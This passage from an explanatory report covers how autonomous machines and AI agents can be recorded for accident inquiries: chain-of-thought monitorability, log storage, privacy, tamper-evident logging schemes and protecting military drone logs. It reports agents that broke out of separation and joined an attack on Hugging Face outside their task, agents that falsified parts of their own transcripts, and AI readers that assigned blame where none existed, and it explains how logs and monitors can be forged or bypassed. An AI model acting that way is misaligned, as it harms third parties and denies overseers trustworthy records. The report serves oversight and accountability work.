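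The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

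The reasoning is still worth keeping. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that monitors given only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Young's results also suggest keeping the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did.

The company that uses an agent may not have the full text of the agent's reasoning to keep. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. Another model writes the summaries and can introduce errors. Investigators who want the original text usually have to ask the provider.

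METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what investigators can learn from original transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that it had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. It learned from them that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task, and a list of commands could not have shown this.

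The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". AI readers may also assign blame where there is none. When Du and Chen showed AI models simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault, the models blamed someone every time, even though the instructions offered "none" as an answer. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. Investigators therefore need to question the recorded actions as well as the recorded reasoning.

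Written reasoning is most useful as a source of leads. If an agent wrote that it deleted the tax records because they looked like duplicates, investigators can replay the task with files that look less alike. If the agent still deletes them, its stated reason was probably not the real one.

### How much space does a record take?

The sizes below are illustrative. They assume a ten-minute drone flight and an AI agent that reads and writes a million tokens.

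| Record | Calculation | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects the drone detected | 10 objects × 32 bytes × 10 times a second × 600 seconds | 1.9 MB |
| Compressed video | 5 Mbit/s × 600 seconds | 375 MB |
| Exact images, last 10 seconds | 100 images × 1.23 MB | 123 MB |
| Exact images, whole flight | 6,000 images × 1.23 MB | 7.4 GB |
| The agent's text | 1 million tokens × 4 bytes | 4 MB |
| The agent's internal values | 1 million tokens × 2 MB | 2 TB |

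Thirty-two bytes is enough for a useful entry. It could hold the time (8 bytes), a number identifying the object (4), its type (2), the recogniser's confidence (2) and the object's position in the image (16).

The table lists compressed video and exact images separately because compression discards detail. A person can still see what was there in compressed video, but a recogniser may respond differently to it than to the original image, especially in a close case. The exact images in the table are 640 pixels square, at three bytes per pixel. Saving them only for the last ten seconds takes less space than video of the whole flight and would let investigators replay the final choice of target.

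The 2 MB of internal values per token assumes a model with 100 layers that saves 10,000 two-byte numbers from each. This is a conservative assumption, since a large model calculates many more numbers than that. Even so, the internal values take up 500,000 times as much space as the text. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would need 4 TB of storage per day for the text and 2 million TB for the internal values.

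Keeping the model takes much less storage than keeping its internal values, because a single copy serves every user of that version. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 TB, as much as the internal values for the one agent's million tokens. Each log entry then needs only a hash of the model file to identify the version.

Limited storage rarely justifies having no basic log, although it does rule out keeping everything. The Russian drones sent against Zaporizhzhia had room for terrain images, so if they kept no list of detected objects, it was not because they lacked the 1.9 MB needed to store one.

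### Overwriting, triggers and sampling

Machines that work every day produce far more data than one flight does, so designers have to decide what to discard. A recorder can overwrite its oldest data, save data only when triggered, or keep a random sample.

A recorder that continuously overwrites old data can capture an accident even if the machine doesn't detect it, but somebody has to stop the recorder before that data is overwritten, as the lost cockpit recordings showed. A trigger removes this deadline by immediately saving important data where it won't be overwritten, but it works only if the machine detects that something has happened.

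Suppose a delivery robot saves 30 seconds of video whenever its bumper touches something or it brakes hard. It cuts in front of a woman with a walking stick. She steps back, falls and breaks her wrist behind the robot, where its camera can't see her. The robot hasn't touched anything or braked, so it saves no video. When she complains five days later, the company can truthfully reply that its robot recorded no incident.

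Saving records only when a trigger fires can bias the files, which is more serious than an occasional gap, because the trigger often depends on the same sensors and software whose failure caused the harm. If a fleet of robots injures 50 people in a year and detects 40 of the injuries, the company's files will contain only those 40. An engineer who studied only those files might conclude that the robots detect every injury. A car that hits a pedestrian without triggering its event data recorder creates the same kind of bias.

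Triggers from outside the machine help correct this. A bystander could press a button on the robot, or the company could save the data when it receives a complaint. Both depend on the data still being there, so outside triggers work best when the robot keeps its data for a long time before overwriting it.

Du and Chen's system needs a triggering event at a particular time, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover harm that builds up gradually. For example, a recruitment agent might slightly underrate applicants from one district while each decision looks ordinary. Random sampling is better for detecting this kind of harm. If a company keeps full records of 1% of 100,000 applications, and half the applications come from that district, it has about 500 records from the district and 500 from elsewhere, enough for a ten-point difference in rejection rates to stand out. But there is only a 1%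 chance that the company has kept a full record of any particular applicant's case.

A designer can combine the methods. In another illustrative calculation, a robot that works eight hours a day produces about 92 MB of object lists and 18 GB of compressed video. A 64 GB memory card could hold the lists for 90 working days and the video for the last three. By the time the woman complained, the video would be gone. The lists might still show a pedestrian close to the robot at the right time, but only if the software had detected her. With a 256 GB card, the robot could keep about 13 days of video, which would still include the incident when she complained.

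### Privacy limits on keeping data

Thirteen days of street video also shows thousands of people whom the robot never harmed. An agent's records can be even more revealing. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident reports usually lack an agent's chain of thought and browser history, although both could help explain what went wrong. They also acknowledge that thorough investigation can conflict with privacy.

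The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. "Necessary" is hard to apply to accident records because nobody can tell, when video is recorded, which 30 seconds an inquiry will need. If the chance of a complaint were reason enough for a company to keep everything for years, almost any amount of surveillance would be justified.

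People can also ask an organisation to erase data about them. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed for a legal claim, and it lets people ask an organisation to keep their data for that purpose when it would otherwise delete it. This could help the woman with the broken wrist, but only if she knows whose robot it was and asks before the video is deleted.

Privacy measures can also interfere with replay. If the company blurs faces before storing the images, the recogniser may no longer respond to them as it did originally. If a customer's name is deleted from an agent's log, the model receives different text in the replay, which could matter if the agent confused two customers with similar names.

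It makes sense to keep different kinds of data for different periods. Object lists contain no faces, so a company can justify keeping them for months, although a precise time and place may still identify someone. Exact images and full conversations are more intrusive and need a shorter limit, which the company should suspend as soon as anyone reports harm. It should also publish that limit and put its name and telephone number on the robot, so an injured person knows whom to contact and how soon.

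## Can a record be protected from the people it might incriminate?

A company that keeps its delivery robots' logs for months still controls them when somebody complains. The holder of a record is often the party with the most to lose from it. Carmakers hold crash data, armies hold their weapons' data, and software companies hold their agents' logs. Most of them may never alter anything, but an injured person can't tell an unaltered log from a doctored one unless the record-keeping method makes changes visible.

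Suppose a delivery robot hits a man on a pavement, and its log contains three entries:

1. 14:03:07, recogniser output: person, 71%
2. 14:03:08, decision: continue at 6 km/h
3. 14:03:09, bumper contact

The company could attack this record in five ways.

| Attack | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Altering an entry | Changing "person" to "shadow" in entry 1 after the accident |
| Deleting an entry | Removing entry 2 |
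| Cutting off the end | Removing entry 3, so that the log stops before the collision |
| Never writing an entry | Programming the robot not to log any detection below 80% |
| Writing a false entry | Programming the robot to log "shadow" whenever it doesn't brake |

### Chaining the entries together

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones, which are often 32 bytes long.

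| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recogniser output: person, 71% | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Decision: continue at 6 km/h | 7c1e | a942 |
| 3 | Bumper contact | a942 | 03fb |

If somebody changes "person" to "shadow", the hash of entry 1 changes too, perhaps to 51d0. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 contains a942 and nothing left in the log has that hash. But deleting entry 3 doesn't break the chain, because the two remaining entries still match.

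A more careful forger would repair the chain. After altering entry 1, the company could put the new hash, 51d0, into entry 2, recalculate that entry's hash, put the result into entry 3 and recalculate again. The new chain would be consistent, but it would end in a different hash, such as b86a. This requires no secret, because anyone can calculate a hash, and an ordinary computer can do it for a million entries in seconds. A hash chain alone therefore exposes accidental damage and careless forgery, but gives no protection against the log's owner.

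### Changing the key after every entry

A robot can also attach to each entry a code calculated from the entry and a secret key. A forger without the key can't produce a valid code for an altered entry. But an intruder who takes over the robot will find the key in its memory.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a solution in 1997, which was to change the key regularly in a way that nobody can reverse. They later gave it a full mathematical treatment in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2003). Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a similar method. After each entry, the machine calculates the hash of its current key, written h(key), adopts the result as its next key and erases the old one. With three entries, it works like this:

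1. The robot shares a first key, K1, with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. It uses K1 to make the code for entry 1, calculates K2 = h(K1) and erases K1.
3. It uses K2 for entry 2, calculates K3 = h(K2) and erases K2.
4. It uses K3 for entry 3, calculates K4 = h(K3) and erases K3.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds only K4. He can use it to calculate K5 and every later key, but not K3 or any earlier key, because there is no practical way to reverse a hash. He therefore can't forge the first three entries. The trusted computer still has K1, so it can calculate all the keys and check all the codes.

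The intruder can still delete entry 3, which leaves two entries with valid codes. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that the trusted computer can't detect this unless it has a record of how many entries there should be. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the machine ends each log with a closing entry, and nobody can shorten a closed log without detection. But a robot that loses power in a collision may never write its closing entry. Ma and Tsudik instead merge all the codes into one, which the robot updates and overwrites at each entry. To pass off a two-entry log as complete, the intruder would need the merged code from after entry 2, which the robot has already overwritten.

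Changing keys protects a log from a later intruder, but not from an owner who has had access from the start. If the delivery company runs both the robot and the trusted computer, it has K1 and can rebuild every key, code and hash. If an insurer holds K1 instead, the company could still program the robot to save a copy of the key before erasing it. The method also doesn't protect entries made after a takeover. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of Schneier and Kelsey's paper, states that the machine will then record "whatever the attacker wants it to write".

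### Depositing hashes with an outsider

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the log's keeper can't be trusted at any stage. They propose that the keeper hand over hashes as it writes the log. If the delivery company had sent 03fb to a regulator at 14:03:10, a rebuilt chain ending in b86a would not match the regulator's copy, which the company can't change. The regulator learns almost nothing about the log's contents from a 32-byte hash. An insurer would be a worse recipient because it might have to pay for the injury. Crosby and Wallach also suggest publishing hashes, for example in a newspaper.

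The company can still rewrite anything it has not yet deposited. If it sends a hash hourly, on the hour, it has about 57 minutes after the collision at 14:03:09 to change the record in its favor. Sending a hash every minute, or as soon as the bumper touches something, would leave much less time.

A dishonest company could also keep two logs and deposit the hash of the true one with the regulator and the hash of the false one with the insurer. Each log would pass its own recipient's check, so the regulator and insurer have to compare hashes with each other. They also have to check the logs against the hashes. Crosby and Wallach stress that if the log's keeper knows nobody will check a particular hash, it can tamper with the entries that hash covers without being caught.

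If the company destroys everything, the regulator can use the deposited hash to show that a log once existed, which disproves any claim that the robot never kept one, but it can't recover the log's contents. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that cryptography can only detect deletion. Preventing it takes a copy elsewhere or a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or paper. They mention Clifford Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer in the 1980s so that an intruder could not wipe the record.

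### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check an old entry in a hash chain against a newly deposited hash, an investigator needs something from every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach use a hash tree instead. For the robot's three entries, the company would build it in three steps:

1. Hash each entry, giving A, B and C.
2. Hash A and B together to give D. Entry 3 has no partner, so hash C with a marker for an empty place to give E.
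3. Hash D and E together to give the root, and deposit the root.

The company can prove to the injured man that entry 1 is genuine without showing him the other entries. It gives him entry 1, B and E. He calculates A from the entry, D from A and B, and the root from D and E. If his root matches the deposited one, nobody has changed entry 1 since the deposit.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels of pairing holds 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, and the proof for any one of them takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A chain of the same length could require about a million hashes, or 34 MB. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison for a log of 80 million entries, their prototype produced a proof of about 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype handled 1,750 new entries a second on a single processor core.

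A small proof also protects privacy, because the company can disclose the entry about this man without revealing anything about the other people its robot passed. The tree also allows deletion by agreement. The company could mark entries close to a collision or complaint as important, delete the unmarked ones after two weeks, and prove that it had kept every marked entry. But this works only if the company marks entries honestly when it adds them, and a company that expected trouble could leave an awkward entry unmarked.

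### Protected hardware

A protected chip can store the robot's signing key where even the company can't read it. The company could then delete an entry but not sign a replacement. Some processors also provide a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that can give outsiders signed evidence of which software it is running. An inspector could use that evidence to check that the robot was running an approved logging program, which would make it harder for the company to leave entries out.

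This kind of hardware has to resist tampering by its owner, who can keep the robot in a workshop for years. Crosby and Wallach note that its security depends on keeping out an attacker with complete physical access, and they prefer methods that require the log's keeper to prove its honesty. Schneier and Kelsey likewise expected tamper resistance to stop most attackers but not all. Outsiders also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

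Even a perfect chip signs whatever data reaches it. The company could cover the camera, or install software upstream of the chip that changes "person" to "shadow", and the chip would sign the result. Protected hardware is still worthwhile because it makes forgery harder, but it works best alongside deposited hashes, so that breaking one chip isn't enough to alter past records.

### Two systems from 2026, and what protection costs

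*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with a tree for every 100 entries in an AI agent's record. It deposits each tree's root, combined with the previous deposit, on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite.

The researchers tested the design by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain exposed altered and deleted entries at nine positions but missed changes to the last entry. Adding the trees exposed all ten. These results apply to a forger who doesn't repair the chain. A dishonest owner would more likely produce a second, internally consistent version of the log, which the researchers tested separately. The chain and trees never exposed this version, while the deposited hashes exposed it every time.

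These results follow almost directly from the design, so the measurements of time, storage and price are more informative. The complete system took a median of 47.6 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20.3 millionths and 272 bytes for a plain log. The researchers estimate that depositing the hashes for 100,000 entries, a little over a day's worth at one entry a second, would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At that rate, with one hash for every 100 entries, the company would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite its newest entries. Depositing a hash for every ten entries would cut this to 10 seconds and raise the price on the cheaper network to about $23.

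A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues say its main advantage is that the parties don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust, but accept that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already chosen an auditor. A regulator could choose an auditor for every delivery robot in a country, so blockchains seem most useful in disputes between organisations with no common authority.

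Audita, the system that Du and Chen built to divide responsibility among machines, also protects the record it relies on. Each machine signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system regularly seals a batch of messages, and the machine's vendor, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same hash of it.

In simulations, forged messages failed the signature check and left Audita's verdict unchanged. When Du and Chen removed the signatures and seals, the same forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 trials. Audita could not stop anyone from deleting messages, but it flagged all 450 deletions and identified the author of each missing message, who may not have deleted it. It also widened its estimated range for each party's responsibility to reflect the lost evidence, and the true value always fell within that range.

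These guarantees assume that nobody steals a key and that the machines influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not assign any to the wrong party. Two robots that exchanged instructions over a private channel could therefore hide part of what they did. The exact calculation also becomes slow because each extra possible cause doubles the work, and it can handle at most about eight causes in one second.

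Aegis, the program that Nian and colleagues tested on AI agents' tool calls, links its signed records in a hash chain. It delays calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds (no more than 23.1 for 99% of calls), including the time to check each call against the rules and send it across a network connection. Agent Flight Recorder took less than a hundredth of that median to record an entry, which suggests that protecting the log accounts for very little of Aegis's delay, though the two teams measured different programs.

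| Attack | Agent Flight Recorder | Audita | Aegis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altering an entry | Detectable after deposit | Detectable after sealing | Detectable unless the forger has the signing key |
| Deleting an entry | Detectable after deposit | Detectable after sealing | Detectable unless the forger has the signing key |
| Cutting off the end | Detectable after deposit | Detectable after sealing | Probably undetectable without an outside copy |
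| Never writing an entry | Undetectable within a batch | Detectable only if another message cites or acknowledges the missing one | Undetectable if the call bypasses the program |
| Writing a false entry | Undetectable | Signature identifies the author but doesn't expose the falsehood | Undetectable |

### Omissions and false entries

Cryptography can show that somebody changed a record after the machine wrote it, but not that the record was complete or true when it was written. If a company programs its robot to log "shadow" whenever it doesn't brake, every hash, signature and deposit will still be valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. A court may even trust a false log more because it has passed every check.

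Sequence numbers are the easiest way to reveal omissions. If the robot's camera numbers its images and the log jumps from 5,002 to 5,006, three images are missing. The numbers must come from a part of the system that the logging software doesn't control, because software that skips an event can also skip giving it a number. They must also be consecutive, because if they only had to increase, a gap wouldn't show that anything was missing.

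Writing log entries at a fixed rate makes it easier to spot when the end of the log is missing. If the robot logs what it detects ten times a second, even when it detects nothing, and the log stops at 14:03:08 while a bystander's video shows the robot still moving at 14:03:12, about 40 entries are missing. Ma and Tsudik object that most systems log events as they happen and that a fixed rate would waste capacity. That is fair for an office server, but a robot already processes camera images at a steady rate.

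*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which two parties' machines exchange messages and each automatically keeps evidence that can be used against the other. Suppose an accounting firm's agent tells a storage service to delete some files. The agent's software sends the command with a signed statement that it has logged the command, and the service replies with a signed statement that it has logged the receipt. If the firm later removes the command from its log, the service can use the firm's signed statement to prove the command was sent, and the firm can likewise prove that the service received it.

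PeerReview also assigns other computers as witnesses to each machine. They collect its signed statements, request its log and replay the recorded inputs through a reference copy of its software. If the replayed output differs from the log, the machine either malfunctioned or falsified its log. This check requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, so it would be difficult to use with many AI agents. Guaranteeing that the witnesses catch every detectable fault creates so much traffic that the system can handle only hundreds of machines, but it can handle far more if its users accept a small chance of missing a fault.

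Matching two parties' records works best when their interests are opposed, as a customer's and a supplier's often are. Two companies with the same owner could agree to leave out the same message. The method can't help when one side, like the man on the pavement, has no log. It also can't test what a machine reports about the outside world. As Haeberlen and colleagues note, a faulty weather station might report a light breeze as a gale, and exposing the error would take another station nearby or a satellite image.

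For the robot, a shop's security camera could serve the same purpose. If the log shows an empty pavement and the shop's video shows a man in front of the robot, something is wrong with the robot's camera, its software or its log. The shop's camera is useful because somebody else owns it. Data from a second sensor inside the robot would be weaker evidence, because the company could falsify it along with the log.

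But the video could not show whether the recogniser had labelled the man "person" or "shadow". To find out, investigators would have to run the robot's image through the same version of the recogniser again. If the recogniser returns "person, 71%" and the log contains "shadow", the log entry is probably false. The company could defeat this test by replacing the image or the recogniser, unless it had deposited hashes of both before anyone knew there would be a dispute. To make false entries risky, a regulator could require companies to save numbered images and deposit hashes of the images and software every minute. This would require no new sensors, but companies would need enough storage to keep the images until somebody complains.

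## Can a weapon keep a record without giving it to the enemy?

Keeping records is more dangerous for an army than for a delivery company, which may lose a lawsuit because of its robots' images. The enemy may reach a weapon before the army does and use its log to kill soldiers.

### The military case against recording

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests that investigators may be able to recover flight logs, altitude data, images and video from a downed drone. The paper is about arms control, but intelligence officers want the same material. A flight log begins where the crew launched the drone, so an enemy who recovers it can learn where to aim. The images show what the sensors can see, a target list shows what the army knows, and the scores from the target-recognition software show which disguises work against it.

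Soldiers look for records in enemy drones. In Petrov (2026), *Военный "Востока": проверяем наличие записей о точках ВСУ в "мозгах" БПЛА*, a Russian state media report, a soldier says his unit shoots down Ukrainian drones and hands over their "brains" for examination because they may contain records of the launch.

If a weapon transmits its log, the enemy can locate the transmitter or jam the signal. Armies want drones that fly without a link partly because jamming is so common, and requiring those drones to transmit would remove much of the benefit of flying without one.

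The argument against onboard recorders is strongest for one-way attack drones. The explosion usually destroys the drone's memory, and a drone that fails to explode often comes down on the enemy's side. The enemy is therefore more likely than the army that launched the drone to read any surviving logs.

A drone without a log can still give away secrets, because it carries whatever it needs to fly and find targets. Ukrainian investigators could read this material in Zaporizhzhia because the Russians had left it unencrypted. A log is easier to protect, since the drone has to read its maps and targeting code in flight but never has to read its log.

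### What China took from the EP-3E

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, an aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. The damaged EP-3E landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes later with its 24 crew. The fullest account of what the US lost is *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, a top-secret report by the Navy and the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence. The Intercept made it public in *Snowden documents reveal scope of secrets exposed to China* (2017).

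The aircraft carried no shredder. The crew attacked the equipment with a dull fire axe about 16 inches long, and mostly hit the screens and controls because those were easiest to reach. The signal processors survived. Crew members threw most of the encryption keys and two laptops out of a hatch, but others packed secret papers into a cabinet because they expected the aircraft to sink. A laptop containing signal-analysis software was left undamaged in the galley. China later returned it with a shattered hard drive, and the assessors believed the Chinese had copied the drive before breaking it.

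Only one crew member had ever taken part in a destruction drill in flight. The assessors concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, and called the crew's overall protection of secret material poor. CBS News reported that a separate Navy investigation found no fault with the crew but recommended regular drills. The two findings are compatible if the main failure was in training, as the assessors thought.

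The capture of the encryption equipment did much less damage. Its designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture it, so its security depended on keys that normally changed daily. Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced every key on board except a worldwide one for GPS. The assessors rated the damage to US encryption as low and the damage to tactical signals intelligence as medium. They recommended developing ways to encrypt laptops so that a captured one would be useless.

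They also found that the crew had brought material on Russia, North Korea, India and the Persian Gulf, none of which the mission required. The inventory left behind was incomplete, so the United States had trouble working out what it had lost. A weapon's log would do less damage if it covered only the current flight and the unit kept a copy of everything it loaded before launch.

### What Iran says it found in the RQ-170

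In late 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone flying for the CIA, and Iran recovered it almost intact. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012), General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said his experts had recovered part of its erased data. He gave dates for its movements between California and Kandahar in 2010, and said it had flown over Osama bin Laden's compound two weeks before US forces killed him. The Associated Press (2012) reported that by December 2012 he was saying Iran had decoded all the data and knew where the drone had travelled "step by step".

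Iran had reason to exaggerate, and Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, said he seriously questioned its ability to do what it claimed. The dates are weak evidence because outsiders could not check them, and Iran might have learned them from another source. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran airs footage allegedly from captured US drone* reports that Iranian television later broadcast video it said came from the drone, including a landing in Kandahar. If the video is genuine, at least some of the drone's data survived.

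The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess* describes a Fox News report that the drone was believed to erase its data after a malfunction, but that a faulty data stream may have prevented this. Several of Hajizadeh's details concerned old workshop visits and flights. If he was telling the truth, the Americans could have kept those records from Iran by clearing the memory before take-off, since a drone doesn't need its 2010 maintenance history to fly over Iran in 2011.

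### Four ways to protect a log in flight

A drone that erases its log on capture needs some way to tell it has been captured, such as a sensor that detects someone opening the case. Overwriting the data is also slow, taking almost 11 minutes for a 64 GB memory card at 100 MB a second. If the drone encrypts its log from the start, it can instead erase the 32-byte key almost instantly, which leaves the log unreadable. But an ordinary crash can also trigger the erasure, destroying evidence the army might have recovered. An army that wanted to hide a mistake could also blame the automatic erasure for the missing log.

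**Encrypting a log that the drone can't read.** Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt data, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. A write-only log could work like this:

1. The army makes a pair of keys for the flight, loads the public key onto the drone and keeps the private key at headquarters.
2. Every second, the drone generates a random temporary key and encrypts that second's entries with it.
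3. The drone encrypts the temporary key with the public key and stores it beside the entries.
4. The drone erases the readable entries and the unencrypted temporary key.

The method uses temporary keys because public-key encryption is too slow for large amounts of data. Someone who captures the drone could read at most the last second of the log. Each flight has its own pair of keys, so a stolen private key opens only one log. The method doesn't prove who wrote the log, because anyone who finds the public key can encrypt a false log. The drone would therefore also need the tamper-evident codes used in secure logging.

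If the enemy captures the weapon, they have its memory but the launching army has the private key, so neither can read the log without the other. An inquiry would need both sides to cooperate, which is unlikely during a war but might be possible after a ceasefire. Encryption also doesn't protect the log from an explosion.

The drone could transmit a single 32-byte log entry about the target it had chosen, which would take about a fortieth of a second at 10,000 bits a second. A reusable drone could wait to transmit until it had left the enemy's range. A one-way drone would have to transmit just before impact, when revealing its position matters least, but jamming near the target might block the message. The entry would contain no image, so investigators could learn that the software had classified the target as "lorry, 81%" but couldn't replay the decision.

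One option is to keep the record away from the weapon. Fox News reported that some surveillance systems stream video to operators on the ground and store little on board. A more recent US loss illustrates the advantage. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes how, in August 2025, a crew in South Dakota made a forced landing with a Reaper that had lost power. US forces removed the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest. Air Force investigators still concluded that a damaged wire in the fuel system was the likely cause, probably with the help of data the crew had received.

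A drone with no long-range link could pass its log to a second aircraft nearby. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces already use larger drones as motherships, and that Russian developers have reportedly introduced drones that relay signals for others. A short-range signal is harder to detect than a long-range one, but the enemy could still detect it, and might shoot down the second aircraft with several drones' logs on board.

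### A record made before launch

The unit can make one useful record without requiring anything from the weapon in flight. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a system that this idea adapts, meant to verify that a person ordered each attack by a remotely controlled weapon. The control station would record the operator's screen, hands and commands, with codes identifying the operator and the commander. A "glass box", named for its public design, would store a time stamp and a hash of the recording. The station would also send the time stamp and hash to the weapon, to prove that the two were in contact.

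A drone without an antenna can't take part in that exchange, but its unit can still write down what it is about to launch and deposit a hash of the record with an outsider. For example, the unit might save the record at 05:40, deposit the hash at 05:45 and launch at 05:55.

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Drone | Serial number 20817, also stamped on the motor |
| Software | Version 4.2, with a hash of the file |
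| Target types | Tank, artillery gun, military lorry |
| Permitted area | A rectangle 2 km by 3 km, east of the river |
| Permitted time | 06:00 to 06:25 |
| Expected civilians | None; a report three days earlier said the village was empty |
| Authorised by | A named major |

At 06:18 the drone hits a bus inside the rectangle and kills four villagers. It has sent nothing, and the explosion destroys its memory but not its motor.

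| Question | What the record contributes |
| --- | --- |
| What happened? | Little: the serial number links the wreckage to this launch, and the strike was within the permitted area and time |
| Why did the system do it? | No direct answer, but it identifies the software to test, and military lorries were among the permitted targets |
| Who set the system up or let it act? | The major, with these settings |
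| Could anyone have prevented the harm? | It shows what the major relied on, so investigators can ask whether newer information was available |

Investigators could now test how often version 4.2 mistakes a bus for a military lorry. If the bus had been a kilometre outside the rectangle, they would have more reason to question the people who built and tested the navigation. The hash prevents the army from secretly removing "military lorry" from the list afterwards.

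Gubrud and Altmann say that a stolen database of hashes would reveal only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the long recordings they had in mind, but an enemy could work out the contents of a short form by hashing every possible combination of entries and looking for a match. If the other entries are predictable, 50 possible officers, 200 areas, 1,440 starting minutes and 10 software versions make 144 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could hash in minutes. The unit can prevent this by adding a secret 16-byte random number to each record before hashing it.

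The timing of deposits could also warn an enemy that an attack was coming. To avoid this, the army could deposit one combined hash every ten minutes, whether or not it had launched anything. A unit would then have to wait up to ten minutes to launch. This seems acceptable for a planned strike but not for a unit under attack, which would need to have deposited a more general authorisation in advance.

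Storage isn't an obstacle, since records of a million launches at 1,000 bytes each would take up 1 GB. False or careless entries are a bigger problem. A busy unit might write "none" under expected civilians every time. The army could also launch without depositing a record. Software that prevents the drone from arming without a receipt would help, but the army controls that software. If an outsider held a register of serial numbers, investigators could at least show that a drone they had found should have had a record.

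### Who should hold the keys?

Investigators need the pre-launch record as well as its hash, and they can't read an encrypted log without the private key. Armies are unlikely to leave their drones' logs readable to outside investigators, so someone has to hold the keys and be willing to use them.

A state would most easily accept a national inspector, such as a defence ministry's inspector general, as the holder of the record, because the inspector would be subject to the state's own secrecy laws. But the government can limit what its overseers see. After the EP-3E landed, the chairman of the House intelligence committee asked for a transcript of the surviving Chinese pilot's conversation with his controller. The defence secretary's guidance restricted it to selected officials, who did not include the chairman. A government that withholds one transcript from a committee chairman may well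 refuse an inspector permanent access to its weapons' logs. It can also reasonably fear leaks, since the assessment that describes this refusal was secret and still leaked.

An international body would be more independent, but a state might worry that the body's staff included citizens of hostile countries, or that a single break-in would expose many armies' logs. Altmann (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024) expects armed forces to regard inspection of their software as much too intrusive, and would therefore give the body only hashes of the data. The state would keep the data and hand them over on request once they no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps months later. The body could choose attacks to review at random or because something looked suspicious.

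This limits what the body could leak, but it still depends on the state to produce the data. Altmann calls political will the main problem. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University examined 128 arms control agreements and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. But Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some bans, including the one on blinding lasers, without any compliance measures. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because a drone attack can look the same from outside whether a person or software chose the target.

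A court could order disclosure, hear both sides and examine secrets in private. But courts normally act only once there is a case, so someone else would have to keep the keys until then. States may refuse to accept an international court because their own soldiers and ministers could be defendants. Russia and the United States have not joined the International Criminal Court. States might accept their own courts more readily, but victims on the other side of a front line would struggle to bring a case there.

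The three could also share a key so that any two of them can open a log but none can alone. Suppose the key is 7. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 at each step, and give each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can work out the line from their points and find the 7, but one holder can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

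Sharing the key protects against one careless or dishonest holder, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a log is opened. If the court and the international body can open it together, the state loses its veto and may refuse to join. If the national inspector must always take part, the state can block any inquiry by controlling the inspector.

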